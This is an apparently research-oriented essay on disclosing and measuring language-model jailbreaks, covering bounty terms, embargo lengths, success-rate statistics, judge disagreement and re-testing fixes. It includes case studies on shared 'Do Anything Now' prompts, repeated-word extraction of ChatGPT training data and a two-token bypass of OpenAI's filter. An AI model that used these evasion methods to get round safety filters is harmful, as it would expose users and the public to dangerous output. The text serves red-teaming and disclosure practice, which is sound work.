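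The large rewards are for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward to $50,000 for one that gets a model to answer a set of biosafety questions. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed information about biological threats past the company's filters. Both companies choose the participants and require them to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

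Anthropic's terms are a serious problem for anyone who wants to write a paper, because participants may not disclose any jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed it. They also may not share the test questions or information about the models, though Anthropic may publish whatever they submit. Researchers who already have a finding should settle before they apply whether they can publish it, since it may be hard to separate that finding from their later work.

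### What to send

For security flaws, Anthropic asks for the type and severity of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, a working demonstration, the possible effects, any suggested fix, and any plans to publish. For jailbreaks, it asks for enough detail to replicate the problem, though most of the security list is suitable too. Because a model's answers vary, the report should also include the exact model, the test dates, and how many attempts succeeded. One screenshot of a harmful answer could come from an attack that works every time or from one that works once in a hundred tries. Piao and colleagues found five companies that excluded some AI flaws because nobody could reproduce them reliably.

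Authors also have to decide how much of the attack to share. If they send a single string, the developer may block only that string and close the case, as at least one company seems to have done in 2023. If they explain how they found the string and include several variants with the same cause, the developer has a chance to fix that cause. Anthropic's bounty rules give only one reward for several flaws with the same underlying cause, so there is little reason to report them separately.

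The report to the developer should say when the authors plan to publish and what they intend to leave out. They can also ask when a fix will go live, whether it changes the model or only a filter, and whether they will still be able to test the old version. Anthropic promises reporters its best efforts to keep them updated but doesn't promise to answer these questions, and other companies may offer no more. Even a partial answer will help explain why the attack stopped working.

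If the danger isn't urgent, the authors should finish their measurements before they send the developer anything, because the model may change or disappear. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, withdrew it on 12 June, and brought it back on 1 July with a new filter. A team halfway through an experiment on 12 June would have had no model to test for 19 days, and then a different system. But if the attack gives people something really dangerous, the authors shouldn't delay the warning to get better results.

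### Ninety days and forty-five

The best-known convention comes from Google Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software as well as Google's own. Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a vendor has 90 days from the report to release a patch. If it does so on day p, the team publishes on day

D = p + 30, where p ≤ 90,

and if there is no patch, D = 90. A vendor that patches on day 47 will therefore see the details published on day 77. The additional 30 days let users install the patch. A vendor that needs slightly longer can ask for up to 14 days' grace, which moves publication to day 120. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets 7 days instead of 90.

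CERT/CC publishes after 45 days, whether or not a patch exists. Its staff say 45 days is already hard for a large organisation, and a shorter deadline wouldn't realistically help. They say they don't wait for the vendor because, without a dependable route to publication, researchers often feel they have to go public to force the vendor to act. CERT/CC shortens the wait when a threat is especially serious or attackers are exploiting the flaw, and extends it when the repair requires a change to a standard or to the core of an operating system.

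Project Zero's formula works only if there is a patch date, p. Anthropic said that its new filter blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. The filter could count as a patch, but only for that one technique, and it sometimes fails. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. If p is the day the whole vulnerability class disappears, an author who waits for it may never publish.

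The 30 days for installation make little sense for a hosted model, because the developer changes it for everyone at once. With an open-weight model, there may be nothing to install. If five developers are affected, p could be different for each of them, and undefined for some.

Jailbreaks are also easy to rediscover. A person can come across one by rephrasing a question, whereas finding a flaw in a web browser takes specialist skill. Popular jailbreak prompts have also circulated openly for months. If, for illustration, there were a 5% chance each week that someone else would find the attack, the probability of it staying secret would be about 72% for 45 days and 52% for 90 days. For an attack that took months of expert work, the weekly chance would be much lower, and a long embargo would protect more people. Once a jailbreak is circulating, the closest software rule is the 7-day one.

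Project Zero is testing a newer practice that may suit jailbreaks better than its deadlines do. About a week after reporting a vulnerability, the team publishes the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date the 90-day deadline expires, but no technical details (Willis, 2025). Jailbreak researchers could do the same in a few lines, which would give readers a public record of the report date. However, some people will start looking for the attack, which matters more when it is easy to find.

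The companies set deadlines more readily for others than for themselves. When Anthropic reports flaws in other people's software, it aims to share the details after 30 days for the more serious ones and 45 days for the rest, or after a patch. Under its policy for flaws in its own systems, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it has confirmed in writing that they may. It sets no date after which they may publish without that confirmation. Jailbreaks fall outside the policy's scope, so it isn't clear whether the request or the company's promise not to sue applies to them. An author should ask before relying on that promise.

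### How quickly fixes have come

Few cases have enough dates to check the common claim that developers fix reported jailbreaks within weeks. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, a 2026 paper, looks like a promising case. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google conceal from users the reasoning their models write out before answering, and the researchers found a way to recover it that involved a jailbreak. Willison quotes the researchers' statement that all the companies acknowledged the report and that the same attacks then stopped working.

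| Finding | Developers told | What happened to the attack | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffixes | A few days before publication | Companies blocked published strings that summer; others still worked in December | 27 July 2023 |
| Amazon's report on Fable 5 | Date unknown, but Anthropic had seen it by 12 June 2026 | New filter announced on 30 June, in use from 1 July | Existence known from 12 June 2026 |
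| Hidden reasoning | Date unknown | Stopped working after the report | By 11 August 2026 |
| Malinor's claim about Claude | 94 days before the end of the count | No substantive reply, according to Malinor | By 22 May 2026 |

Only the Fable 5 case gives us something close to an interval, the 18 days from the government's order to the announcement of the new filter. That supports "within weeks", but Anthropic had unusually strong reasons to hurry, since it couldn't offer either model to the general public in the meantime. The figure of over 99% is Anthropic's own, and Poireault's press report repeats it with that attribution, so the report is not a second measurement.

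All three companies stopped the hidden-reasoning attack before publication, but without the date of the report we can't tell whether this took days or months. The attack may also have been easier to stop than most jailbreaks, because part of it depended on how the companies' systems handled the concealed text, which engineers can change as they would other software.

Malinor's claim and the long-lived shared prompts of 2023 point in the other direction. The table probably also leaves out many slow cases, because a fix that never happened has no date and rarely makes the news. A fix might arrive within weeks, especially if the attack is embarrassing and easy to block, but four cases, two without a usable start date and one unconfirmed, are too few to estimate a typical time.

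### Publish now, wait, or keep the details back

The best argument for publishing at once is that secrecy mostly protects the developer. Attackers may already have the jailbreak, while companies that build products on the model can't add their own checks until they hear about it. If publication waits for a fix, other researchers also lose their chance to test the unfixed version, and a hosted model's old version may never be available again. The developer may also not act on a private report. Piao and colleagues describe an earlier team that told several companies about a flaw in their language software. The team received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the flaw at the time.

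This is a good argument against waiting indefinitely, but it doesn't show that authors should give no notice. A week's warning does little harm, and the authors can let a few independent researchers repeat the tests privately before the developer acts. Publication can't be undone, so if the jailbreak gives detailed help with something like a biological weapon, the authors need to be quite sure that attackers already have it.

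Supporters of an embargo can point out that most people who would misuse a jailbreak will copy it from somewhere rather than discover it themselves, so even an imperfect filter, in place before the paper appears, will stop many of them. CERT/CC similarly says that, without evidence of exploitation, announcing a flaw needlessly may not serve public safety. Critics can answer that the developer may use the wait to block one string, and readers will then believe the problem is fixed when the developer has blocked only the paper's example. I think this is a reason to tell the developer about the whole family of attacks and re-test before publishing, more than to skip the wait.

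Setting a fixed end date for the delay before publication matters more than the length of the delay. Without one, the developer decides when the public learns about a weakness in its own product, and it has an incentive to put that off.

Withholding details makes most sense when delaying publication would not help. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and an attack that exploits something basic about how models work may have no foreseeable fix. In such cases authors can publish the success rate and a general account of the cause, but leave out the material needed to carry out the attack. Most readers want to know whether the weakness exists and how serious it is, and don't need a working prompt for that.

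When a paper withholds an attack, readers have to take the claim on trust. When the government acted on the Fable 5 finding, Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak and that the official letter gave no details. Outsiders could not judge who was right. The discussion improved once Moussouris had read the report and could describe what the researchers had done. She said that Anthropic was not paying her, though Anthropic had chosen to show her the report. Authors who withhold an attack should likewise let someone read it, preferably someone independent of both them and the developer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has done this kind of work, and tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the change. The public learned of its verdict, that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong, from Anthropic's announcement.

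### Setting the date

We have no evidence for calculating how long authors should wait before publishing, so any number is a judgement. If a jailbreak is already circulating, or produces nothing worse than bad language, authors can publish when they like and send the developer a copy as a courtesy. For a new technique that gets moderately harmful answers from hosted models, 30 to 45 days seems reasonable. That gives the developer time to add a filter and perhaps do some retraining, and the technique has a fair chance of staying secret that long. For a universal jailbreak that gets dangerous and detailed answers, authors should wait the full 90 days, and they may want to keep the working prompts private after that. They should shorten any wait if the attack leaks.

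An embargo need not delay a paper by much. The USENIX timetable left 98 days between submission and decision, so if authors report the flaw to the developer on the day they submit and don't post a preprint, a 90-day embargo ends eight days before the decision. They should tell the developer that reviewers will see the details in confidence, because some developers, Anthropic for example, ask researchers not to reveal flaws to third parties during the embargo. The developer may fix the flaw during review. If reviewers then try the attack and it fails, the authors will have only their records to show that it once worked.

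## Recording a success rate that will soon be out of date

A success rate can go out of date without being wrong. Suppose an attack gets harmful answers to 30 of 50 requests in March, and the developer changes the model in April. The 60% rate is now stale, but it was true of the March model. A wrong rate was never true, perhaps because the judge counted useless answers as successes or because the requests went to a different model from the one the paper names. A reviewer who tries the attack in May and sees it fail can't tell which kind of rate the paper contains. Telling them apart requires a good record of the March tests, which the authors have to make before they write to the developer.

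### What to save

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues set out a minimum record for checking and repeating a jailbreak evaluation, and admit that they may not have every item for their own study. For a hosted model that may soon change, authors should save at least the following.

| Item | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Model | The full snapshot name, and any model name that the server sends back with its answers |
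| Access route | API, website, app or another company's product, and the country |
| Dates | The date and time of every request |
| System prompt | The exact text, or a note that it was empty or hidden |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, maximum answer length, random seed and anything else the user can set |
| Tries | How many the team allowed for each request, how many it used, and when it stopped |
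| Transcripts | Every prompt and answer in order, including refusals, errors and retries |
| Judge | The rule or model, its version, instructions, settings and threshold, and every score it gave |
| Baseline | Results for the same requests without the attack, with the same settings and number of tries |

The system prompt is text that an operator puts before a conversation to set the model's role and rules. API users write their own or leave it empty, but users of a chat product usually can't see it. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At zero the model should always pick the most likely token, but Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found in *The Great Pretender* that some models' answers still varied.

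Authors should state the access channel even if the reporting form doesn't ask for it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. To fix a flaw, developers need to know the model, its version, the access channel and the location, but most of the forms collect only the model's name. "Claude" could mean any of several versions, with or without extended thinking, on Anthropic's website, through its API, or inside a programming tool such as Cursor.

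Recording the time of each request can help reveal a change during an experiment. If a team runs the attack on Monday and the baseline on Friday, and the developer tightens a filter on Wednesday, the attack will seem to have added more than it did. Alternating between attack and baseline requests avoids this. Repeating some of the first requests at the end is also an easy way to check for a change.

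Researchers disagree about whether papers need to report the temperature. Monteuuis and colleagues varied the target model's temperature from 0 to 1, saw success rates move by at most 18 points in no consistent direction, and concluded that papers needn't report it. But readers could easily mistake an 18-point drop for the effect of a fix. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, also found that temperature matters more when an attacker gets many tries. In their tests on Llama 2, plain requests succeeded about 20% of the time on a single try at all but the highest temperatures, while the share that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with the temperature. Writing down the temperature takes seconds, so authors may as well report it.

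The transcripts are the most valuable item to save, because later researchers can score them again. But the law limits what can be kept. Longpre and colleagues warn that possessing child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic, can be a crime, even as evidence of a flaw. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of 17 attacks on nine models, leaves child endangerment out of its test requests, which is the safest course.

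### How precise a rate is

The 2023 suffix paper's 46.9% for GPT-4 came from 182 successes on 388 requests. If those requests were a random sample of the requests that matter, the usual 95% interval for a rate p measured on n requests is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.469 and n = 388, the standard error is about 0.025, and the interval runs from about 42% to 52%. With 50 requests, the number Nguyen and colleagues used, the same rate would have an interval of about 33% to 61%. A re-test that found 40% on 50 requests would therefore be very weak evidence about whether a fix worked.

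The formula is inaccurate near 0% and 100%. For the 8 successes out of 388 against Claude 2, a better method called the Wilson interval gives about 1% to 4%.

These intervals account for chance in which requests the team tested, but not for an inaccurate judge or for variation in the attack's success between runs. The requests in most test sets also aren't a random sample. AdvBench, the collection introduced with the 2023 paper, contains 24 requests about bombs, according to Chu and colleagues. A model that answers one of these may well answer the others, so they provide less information than 24 unrelated requests, and the true uncertainty is larger than the formula suggests.

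If authors save the outcome for each request, they can later compare the same requests before and after a fix. A total of 182 successes doesn't allow that comparison, because nobody can tell which requests succeeded.

### Repeated tries and plain requests

The 46.9% also depends on how many tries the team allowed, since it counted a request as successful if any of four inputs worked. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in K tries is

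1 − (1 − p)^K.

An attack with a 5% chance of success per try has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries (1 − 0.95²⁰). One paper could therefore report 5% and another 64% for the same attack on the same model, and both would be right. Readers can't compare the two rates without knowing how many tries each one allows.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published study, which reported a success rate of 89% for its own method on a Llama 2 model and 31% for GCG, the search behind the 2023 suffixes. The study generated 392 answers to each request with its own method and judged the most promising one, but generated only one answer per request with GCG. A request with only a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 independent tries about 98% of the time, so the two figures can't show which method is better.

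Putting an average success rate into the formula can also mislead. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a model in which the chance of success differs between requests. If half of the requests succeed on 10% of tries and the other half never succeed, the average is 5%, but only about 44% of the requests will succeed at least once in 20 tries, compared with 64% if every request had a 5% chance. Measuring the rate at several numbers of tries is better than calculating one rate from another.

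The baseline needs as many tries as the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each without a jailbreak, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% for the same requests on a single try, and 88% for the best of their 17 attacks. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the two teams used different judges and Chouldechova and colleagues set the temperature very high, but much of the attack's apparent benefit could have come from asking repeatedly.

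A high baseline can also mean that the requests were not very harmful. An attack hasn't bypassed anything if the model would have answered the plain request anyway. Chu and colleagues found that their nine models complied with 42% of the plain requests on average. The figure was 3% for illegal activities but 94% for a category called "AI Usage Disclosure". When Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests, they found some that no company's policy seemed to forbid, including one for tips on using adult dating apps.

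### The same answers under different judges

Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a request into a less common language. They counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%) using a keyword rule, which accepts any answer without a stock phrase of refusal. They counted 4 (2.7%) using a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. They also read 50 of the answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, so these answers contained no refusal but didn't help with the request.

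Huang and colleagues published a broader comparison in July 2026, testing their own judge, JailMeter, and eight existing judges on the same 330 hand-labelled answers from GPT-4o-mini. JailMeter agreed with the human labels on 97% of the answers, while the existing judges agreed on between 29% and 81%. The published error rates can be used to calculate how many answers each judge accepted, and therefore the success rate that a paper using that judge would have reported.

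The table includes the judges from two widely used benchmarks, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. It also includes a judge that searches for refusal phrases and then runs Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, on the remaining answers.

| Judge | Agreement with human labels | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | 22% |
| JailMeter | 97% | 22% |
| StrongREJECT | 81% | 8% |
| HarmBench | 80% | 34% |
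| Refusal phrases and Llama Guard | 78% | 0% |
| Past-tense paper (Andriushchenko and Flammarion) | 69% | 42% |
| Chu and colleagues | 29% | 92% |

Accuracy is a poor guide here. Only 73 of the 330 answers were successes according to the human labels, so a judge could be right 78% of the time by rejecting everything, and the one that used Llama Guard did exactly that. StrongREJECT had the highest accuracy of the existing judges but found only about a quarter of the successes. (Its figures fit a total of 314 answers, so it may have failed to give a usable score for the other 16.)

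The judges would probably agree more on an ordinary set of answers, because Huang and colleagues had removed the obvious refusals.

Changing the model a judge runs on can matter as much as changing its instructions. JailMeter accepted 74 of the 330 answers when it ran on GPT-4o-mini, 82 on the larger GPT-4o, and only 5 on a small Qwen model. StrongREJECT's judge did not find any real successes when Huang and colleagues ran it on GPT-5.1. A record that names the judge but not the model it runs on is therefore incomplete.

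Suppose one team measures a 34% success rate in March with HarmBench's judge, and another team measures 8% in May, after a fix, with StrongREJECT's. The fix may not have caused the drop, because these two judges differed by that much on the same answers. To find out whether the fix or the stricter judge lowered the rate, someone has to score the March answers again with StrongREJECT's judge, which is possible only if the first team kept them.

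Using the same judge twice doesn't completely solve the problem. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. On average, the judge will report

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems, each with a true success rate of 50%. The judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly but makes different kinds of mistakes on the two, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. If these were the same model before and after a fix, the fix would seem to have cut the success rate by 14 percentage points even though it had no effect. This could happen if retraining changed the style of the model's answers. People should therefore check a sample of the judge's decisions from both dates.

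Some judges also give different verdicts on the same answer. Monteuuis and colleagues found that success rates fell by 12 to 24 points when a judge had to rate an answer harmful ten times in a row instead of once. They consider the single-verdict figures inflated, though I'm not sure that an answer rated harmful nine times out of ten should count as a failed attack. At least some of their tests used only ten prompts, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero. That is an easy precaution, but it doesn't prevent a judge from giving the same wrong verdict every time.

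### Wording the claim

A claim about a hosted model should be in the past tense and include the date, the version and the number of tries. These examples use results from 2023.

| Loose claim | Claim that stays true |
|---|---|
| The attack breaks GPT-4 47% of the time. | In tests published on 27 July 2023, at least one of four inputs got gpt4-0314, through the API, to attempt 182 of 388 requests (46.9%, 95% interval 42% to 52%). Without the attack, the rate was 8.0%. |
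| The attack works on ChatGPT. | In a talk dated 9 December 2023, one suffix got ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 to answer one request on the first attempt. |
| Claude 2 resists the attack. | In tests published on 27 July 2023, suffixes built on other models got Claude 2, through the API, to attempt 8 of 388 requests. |

The first claim would be better with the actual test dates, but the publication date at least shows that the tests were run before then. After a fix, the claim that "the attack no longer works" needs to be just as specific. If the authors replayed only one string, they should say that this string failed, on which version and date, and in how many tries.

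### What open-weight models preserve

Nguyen and colleagues could still test Llama 2 and Vicuna three years after the models' release. Anyone who doubts an old result on a model that is still available can run more tries, use another judge, or collect a baseline that the original authors left out.

Chouldechova and colleagues couldn't re-examine the earlier study's comparison between 392 answers and one using saved data alone, so they ran new tests on Llama 2. They found that most sampling settings hardly changed the chance of success on a single try, which partly contradicts the study's claim that some settings make models more vulnerable.

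Having the same parameters doesn't guarantee the same result. Ollama, the program that Nguyen and colleagues used to run the models, has a default temperature of 0.8, and other software may use a different value. Their list of things to record also includes the numerical precision and the format of each request. In their tests, GCG succeeded on 34% of requests to Llama 2 even under the lenient keyword rule, while the 2023 paper had reported between 56% and 88%. A reader who knew only the names of the attack and the model might mistake this for a failed replication, but they had adapted the attacks to the computers available to them and weren't trying to reproduce the original scores.

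Once a provider retires a hosted snapshot, researchers can still rescore the saved answers and check the arithmetic, but they can't get new answers, so they can't add a missing baseline or try a redesigned attack on the old model. They also can't directly confirm that the saved answers came from the model named in the paper.

Authors who attack a hosted model should also run the same code, requests and judge on an open-weight model. A reviewer who can reproduce the open-weight result has some reason to trust the team's methods, although this doesn't confirm the hosted result. Independent tests of the hosted model before the fix would be more direct evidence, as would written confirmation from the developer that its staff reproduced the attack.

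### Letting reviewers see the evidence

Nguyen and colleagues recommend that authors release enough for others to audit an experiment while handling sensitive outputs appropriately, but don't say how. Authors could publish the dates, settings, number of tries, judge's scores and outcome for each request, since these don't enable anyone to carry out the attack. They could give reviewers the prompts and full answers in confidence.

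In the public transcripts, authors can replace each string with a label such as "suffix 3", so that readers can still see where it was reused. Authors can also cut the dangerous details from the answers. Readers then can't check whether an answer was complete, which a strict judge needs to know, so reviewers should see the uncut answers. If there are too many to read, the reviewers should pick a random sample themselves, because authors may be tempted to pick the most impressive ones. For the most dangerous material, letting one or two qualified people inspect the files on a secure computer would be safer than sending copies to every reviewer.

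Reviewers may also wonder whether the authors edited the record after the attack stopped working. Before reporting the attack, the authors can calculate a cryptographic hash of the whole archive, a short code that changes if anyone alters a file. They can then publish the hash or send it to someone independent without disclosing the prompts. A reviewer who later receives the archive can recalculate the hash and check that it matches. A match shows that the files haven't changed since the hash was shared, but not that they were accurate in the first place.

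## Testing what the fix stopped

A failed replay shows that one prompt no longer works on one product. The developer may have blocked that exact string or retrained the model so that the whole method fails, and the user sees a refusal either way. Telling these fixes apart takes several tests, and it helps to know beforehand what each kind could stop.

### Kinds of fix

The easiest fix is a rule that rejects any prompt containing a particular string or pattern. It stops people who paste in the published prompt and rarely blocks anyone else, but it fails once someone changes the part that the rule matches.

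Developers can use a classifier, a model that sorts text into allowed and forbidden, to check prompts before they reach the chatbot or to check the chatbot's answers. An input classifier can stop reworded attacks if it has learned what the attacks have in common. An output classifier only has to recognise harm in the answer, however the user disguised the request, but it may miss harm that isn't obvious from the wording. When Shen and colleagues added three external filters to GPT-3.5, the average success rate of their jailbreak prompts fell by only 9, 3 and 2 percentage points. OpenAI's moderation tool, which reads answers, did much better against the most effective prompt, cutting its success rate from 99% to 56%.

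Disguises are a problem for newer classifiers too. *DecipherGuard* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama Guard stopped 81.64% of harmful prompts, but only 57.48% when the prompts were jailbreaks. A classifier designed to handle jailbreaks stopped 94.05% of the same 18,790 prompts, as measured by its designers.

Further refusal training changes the model itself, so it still has an effect where no filter is running, such as in downloaded copies of a new open-weight model. That effect may extend well beyond the training examples or hardly at all, and the training can also make the model refuse harmless requests that resemble those examples.

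Some attacks need a particular product feature, which the developer can remove or restrict. Willison (2023) described a case in which malicious text could make ChatGPT load an image from an outside address and send the user's data along with the request. OpenAI continued to allow images but made the interface check each image's address before showing it. This was a data leak through prompt injection, not a jailbreak, but the same sort of fix can stop a jailbreak that depends on a feature, however the prompt is worded. The fix works only in the product that the developer changed.

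Finally, a developer can suspend or restrict the account that sent the harmful requests. This doesn't change the model, so anyone else can still use the same prompt. Enforcement does hinder attackers who need hundreds of tries, because each try gives the developer another chance to notice them.

### A re-test in three steps

Developers often combine these fixes and seldom announce which ones they used, so outsiders have to infer them from the results. All three steps below should use the same product, access route, judge and number of tries per request as the original measurement.

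The team should resend the archived prompts character for character, because even a different line break might get past a string filter. It should include the requests that failed the first time as well as those that succeeded. Suppose each of 50 requests has a 60% chance of success on any try, and 30 of them succeeded in March. Replaying only those 30 would give about 18 successes even if the developer had changed nothing, and a careless team would conclude that a fix had stopped 40% of the attacks.

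Authors should test the fix with small edits and paraphrases of the original attack. An edit can break the attack itself, and then the variant's failure is not evidence about the fix. Before they report the attack, they should therefore prepare the variants and check which ones work on the unfixed model, so that they can later test the fix with only those. They may learn little from this if the attack is an adversarial suffix, since a string found by automated search may depend on its exact characters.

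**Running the method again** means producing new prompts for the same requests. If people wrote the original prompts by hand, someone who understands the technique writes the new ones. If a program found them, it searches again with as much computing time and as many tries as before. This step is meant to find results like the new strings that Kolter's team could produce in 2023.

| Exact prompt | Edits and paraphrases | Method run afresh | What the results support |
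|---|---|---|---|
| Works as before | Work as before | Works as before | No effective fix on this access route |
| Fails | Work | Works | A narrow block on the reported wording |
| Fails | Fail | Works | A fix that covers close variants but not the method |
| Fails | Fail | Fails | A broad fix, a weak test, or a change unrelated to the attack |

Results are usually less clear-cut, because an attack can return at half its old rate, so teams should report the three rates next to the old ones instead of just "works" or "fails". If edits succeed but the fresh run fails, the fresh run was probably too small or badly done. If a variant gets through, the developer needs to hear about it before anyone publishes it.

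### What 50 failures allow

Suppose the attack fails in all 50 tries after the fix. If its true success rate is p and the tries are independent, the probability of 50 failures is (1 − p)^50. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

A true success rate of about 6% is therefore still compatible with seeing no successes. After n failures in a row, the upper bound is roughly 3/n, which also gives 6% here. A team would need about 300 failures in a row to bring the bound down to 1%. The difference matters because an attacker can keep trying.

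How strong the evidence from 50 failures is also depends on the attack's old success rate. If the attack used to work 60% of the time, 50 failures in a row are overwhelming evidence that something changed, but if it worked only 5% of the time, a run that long would happen about 8% of the time even if nothing had changed.

The bound applies only to the kind of attempt the team made. Fifty replays of one prompt with the same request provide little evidence about other requests, and if the system gives the same answer each time, they amount to a single attempt. They also don't limit the success rate of paraphrases, because a string filter will stop the exact prompt however many times the team replays it and still let a reworded version through.

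### Changes that pass for a fix

An attack can also stop working without a deliberate fix. The developer may have switched an existing model name to a new model, as OpenAI did with gpt-3.5-turbo in June 2023, and the new model may respond differently for unrelated reasons. A few control requests help distinguish a deliberate fix from an unrelated change in the model.

The first control is the plain harmful request without the attack. If the model now refuses more of these too, it has probably become more cautious in general. The second is a harmless question placed inside the jailbreak prompt. If the model refuses this, it is reacting to the prompt's form rather than to harm in the request. The third is a harmless question on its own, which the model should always answer.

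An attack may fail in re-testing because the developer has restricted the researchers' account. A developer that has seen several hundred harmful requests from one user might suspend the account or apply stricter filters to it, which are harder to recognise than a suspension. A colleague with a separate account can replay a few prompts to check. Opening new accounts to get round a suspension may break the developer's terms, so researchers should ask the developer instead. They should count error messages as missing results, because an outage would otherwise look like a perfect defence.

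A changed judge can lower the rate in the same way, since judges differ in how they score identical answers. If the judge is a hosted model, it may have changed even if the team kept its instructions the same. Re-scoring a sample of the old answers on the day of the re-test will reveal any such change.

### The "Do Anything Now" prompts, before and after November 2023

Shen and colleagues had most of these controls in their study of jailbreak prompts that people shared online. They sorted the 1,405 prompts by similarity of wording into 131 "communities". Most communities were small and circulated for an average of 42 days, compared with 208 days for the larger ones. Among the 11 largest, the time from first to last sighting ranged from 68 to 280 days. These figures measure how long people kept sharing a prompt and its variants, and don't show how long it worked.

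The study is named after one of the earliest groups, in which the user tells ChatGPT to play a character that can "do anything now". The last new prompt in that group appeared on 11 October 2023. Shen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's continued patching may be why no more followed.

To measure success, they took five prompts from each of the 11 largest groups and combined each prompt with 390 questions. They asked each question five times, which gave 1,950 answers per prompt on each model. They repeated the test on three snapshots of GPT-3.5 and added 129 prompts from the smaller groups. The success rates, in per cent, were as follows.

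| Snapshot | Questions alone | 55 prompts from large groups, average | Best of the 55 | 129 other prompts, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0 | 68.5 | 99.8 | 64.4 |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3 | 67.1 | 99.7 | 61.4 |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6 | 10.3 | 47.7 | 16.2 |

The June update made almost no difference. On the November snapshot, 39 of the 55 prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time, yet the model answered the plain questions as often as before. (It answered so many because the test included subjects such as legal advice and political campaigning.) General caution therefore can't explain the drop, and neither can a stricter judge, which would have lowered the first column too. By then, a user who simply asked the question was four times as likely to get an answer as one who used a jailbreak prompt.

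Shen and colleagues then put harmless questions, such as a simple sum, inside the prompts that had stopped working. The November model refused those as well. They inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak prompts. The result supports this, but it can't show whether the safeguard was a separate filter or part of the model's training. A model trained to refuse prompts written in this style would also refuse the sum.

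They next reworded the prompts in several automatic ways. Depending on the method, the average success rate rose from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, and the best prompt's rate rose from 47.7% to between 52% and 86%. The safeguard therefore missed many close variants but still stopped a good share, since no method restored the March rates. Improving on a typical prompt took 7 to 10 rewordings on average, and improving on the best one took fewer than four, so a single careless edit would probably have achieved less than these rates suggest.

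Nobody reran a method from scratch here, so the evidence for the third step is indirect. Three of the 129 prompts from the smaller groups still succeeded more than 80% of the time on the November snapshot. The safeguard seems to have missed these old prompts, perhaps because fewer people were using them.

It is unclear whether the researchers' own report led to the change. They told OpenAI and four other organisations about their findings, but only LMSYS, which makes Vicuna, had acknowledged the report by the time they submitted the paper.

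### A word repeated, and then a phrase

The second case, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023), describes an attack that made ChatGPT reveal passages from its training data, which can include people's contact details. Asking for such passages isn't a harmful request in the usual sense, but OpenAI had said it trained GPT-4 not to reveal them, and the attack got round such training in GPT-3.5.

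The researchers asked the model to repeat one word endlessly. After a while it sometimes produced unrelated text instead, and a small part of that text was copied word for word from its training data. They counted text as copied only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched a nine-terabyte collection of text from the internet. They recovered more than 10,000 passages for about $200 in fees.

A member of the team noticed the odd behaviour on 11 July 2023, but the team did not realise until 31 July that the model was reproducing training data. By early August other people had independently found the same trick, also without recognising the text as training data. The team sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August, waited 90 days, and published on 28 November.

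The team's blog post released with the paper, titled *Extracting training data from ChatGPT*, distinguished an exploit, which is a particular attack, from the vulnerability it uses. The team wrote that a filter for repeated words would be easy to add but would be "just a patch for that specific exploit". The model would still have memorised its training data and could still drift, so a different prompt might extract the data.

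Journalists soon re-tested the attack. Dark Reading's *Simple Hacking Technique Can Extract ChatGPT Training Data* reported that some of the paper's prompts did not produce the described output, and that it was unclear whether OpenAI had fixed the problem. A few tries were unlikely to settle this, because even on the unfixed model, most of the text that followed the repetition was nonsense, and a reader without the researchers' collection would struggle to recognise a copied passage.

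Engineers at the file-storage company Dropbox, which used OpenAI's models in its products, tested the fix more carefully. In *Bye Bye Bye*, Breitenbach and Wood (2024) show a request from 4 January 2024 that OpenAI refused because it repeated a single token too often. Within days they found that repeating a sequence of two tokens still worked on GPT-3.5, and they got similar results from GPT-4. The filter targeted repeated single tokens, which the original paper had emphasized, so a small change to the attack avoided it.

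The two teams used different standards of success. The longest matching stretch that Breitenbach and Wood list for GPT-3.5 is 43 tokens, short of the 50 that Nasr and colleagues required. Several of the matching stretches came from the same web page, so they are very unlikely to be chance, and OpenAI confirmed that both models were revealing training data. Still, a reviewer applying the 50-token rule to that one answer would have recorded the attack as a failure and might have concluded that the first fix was complete.

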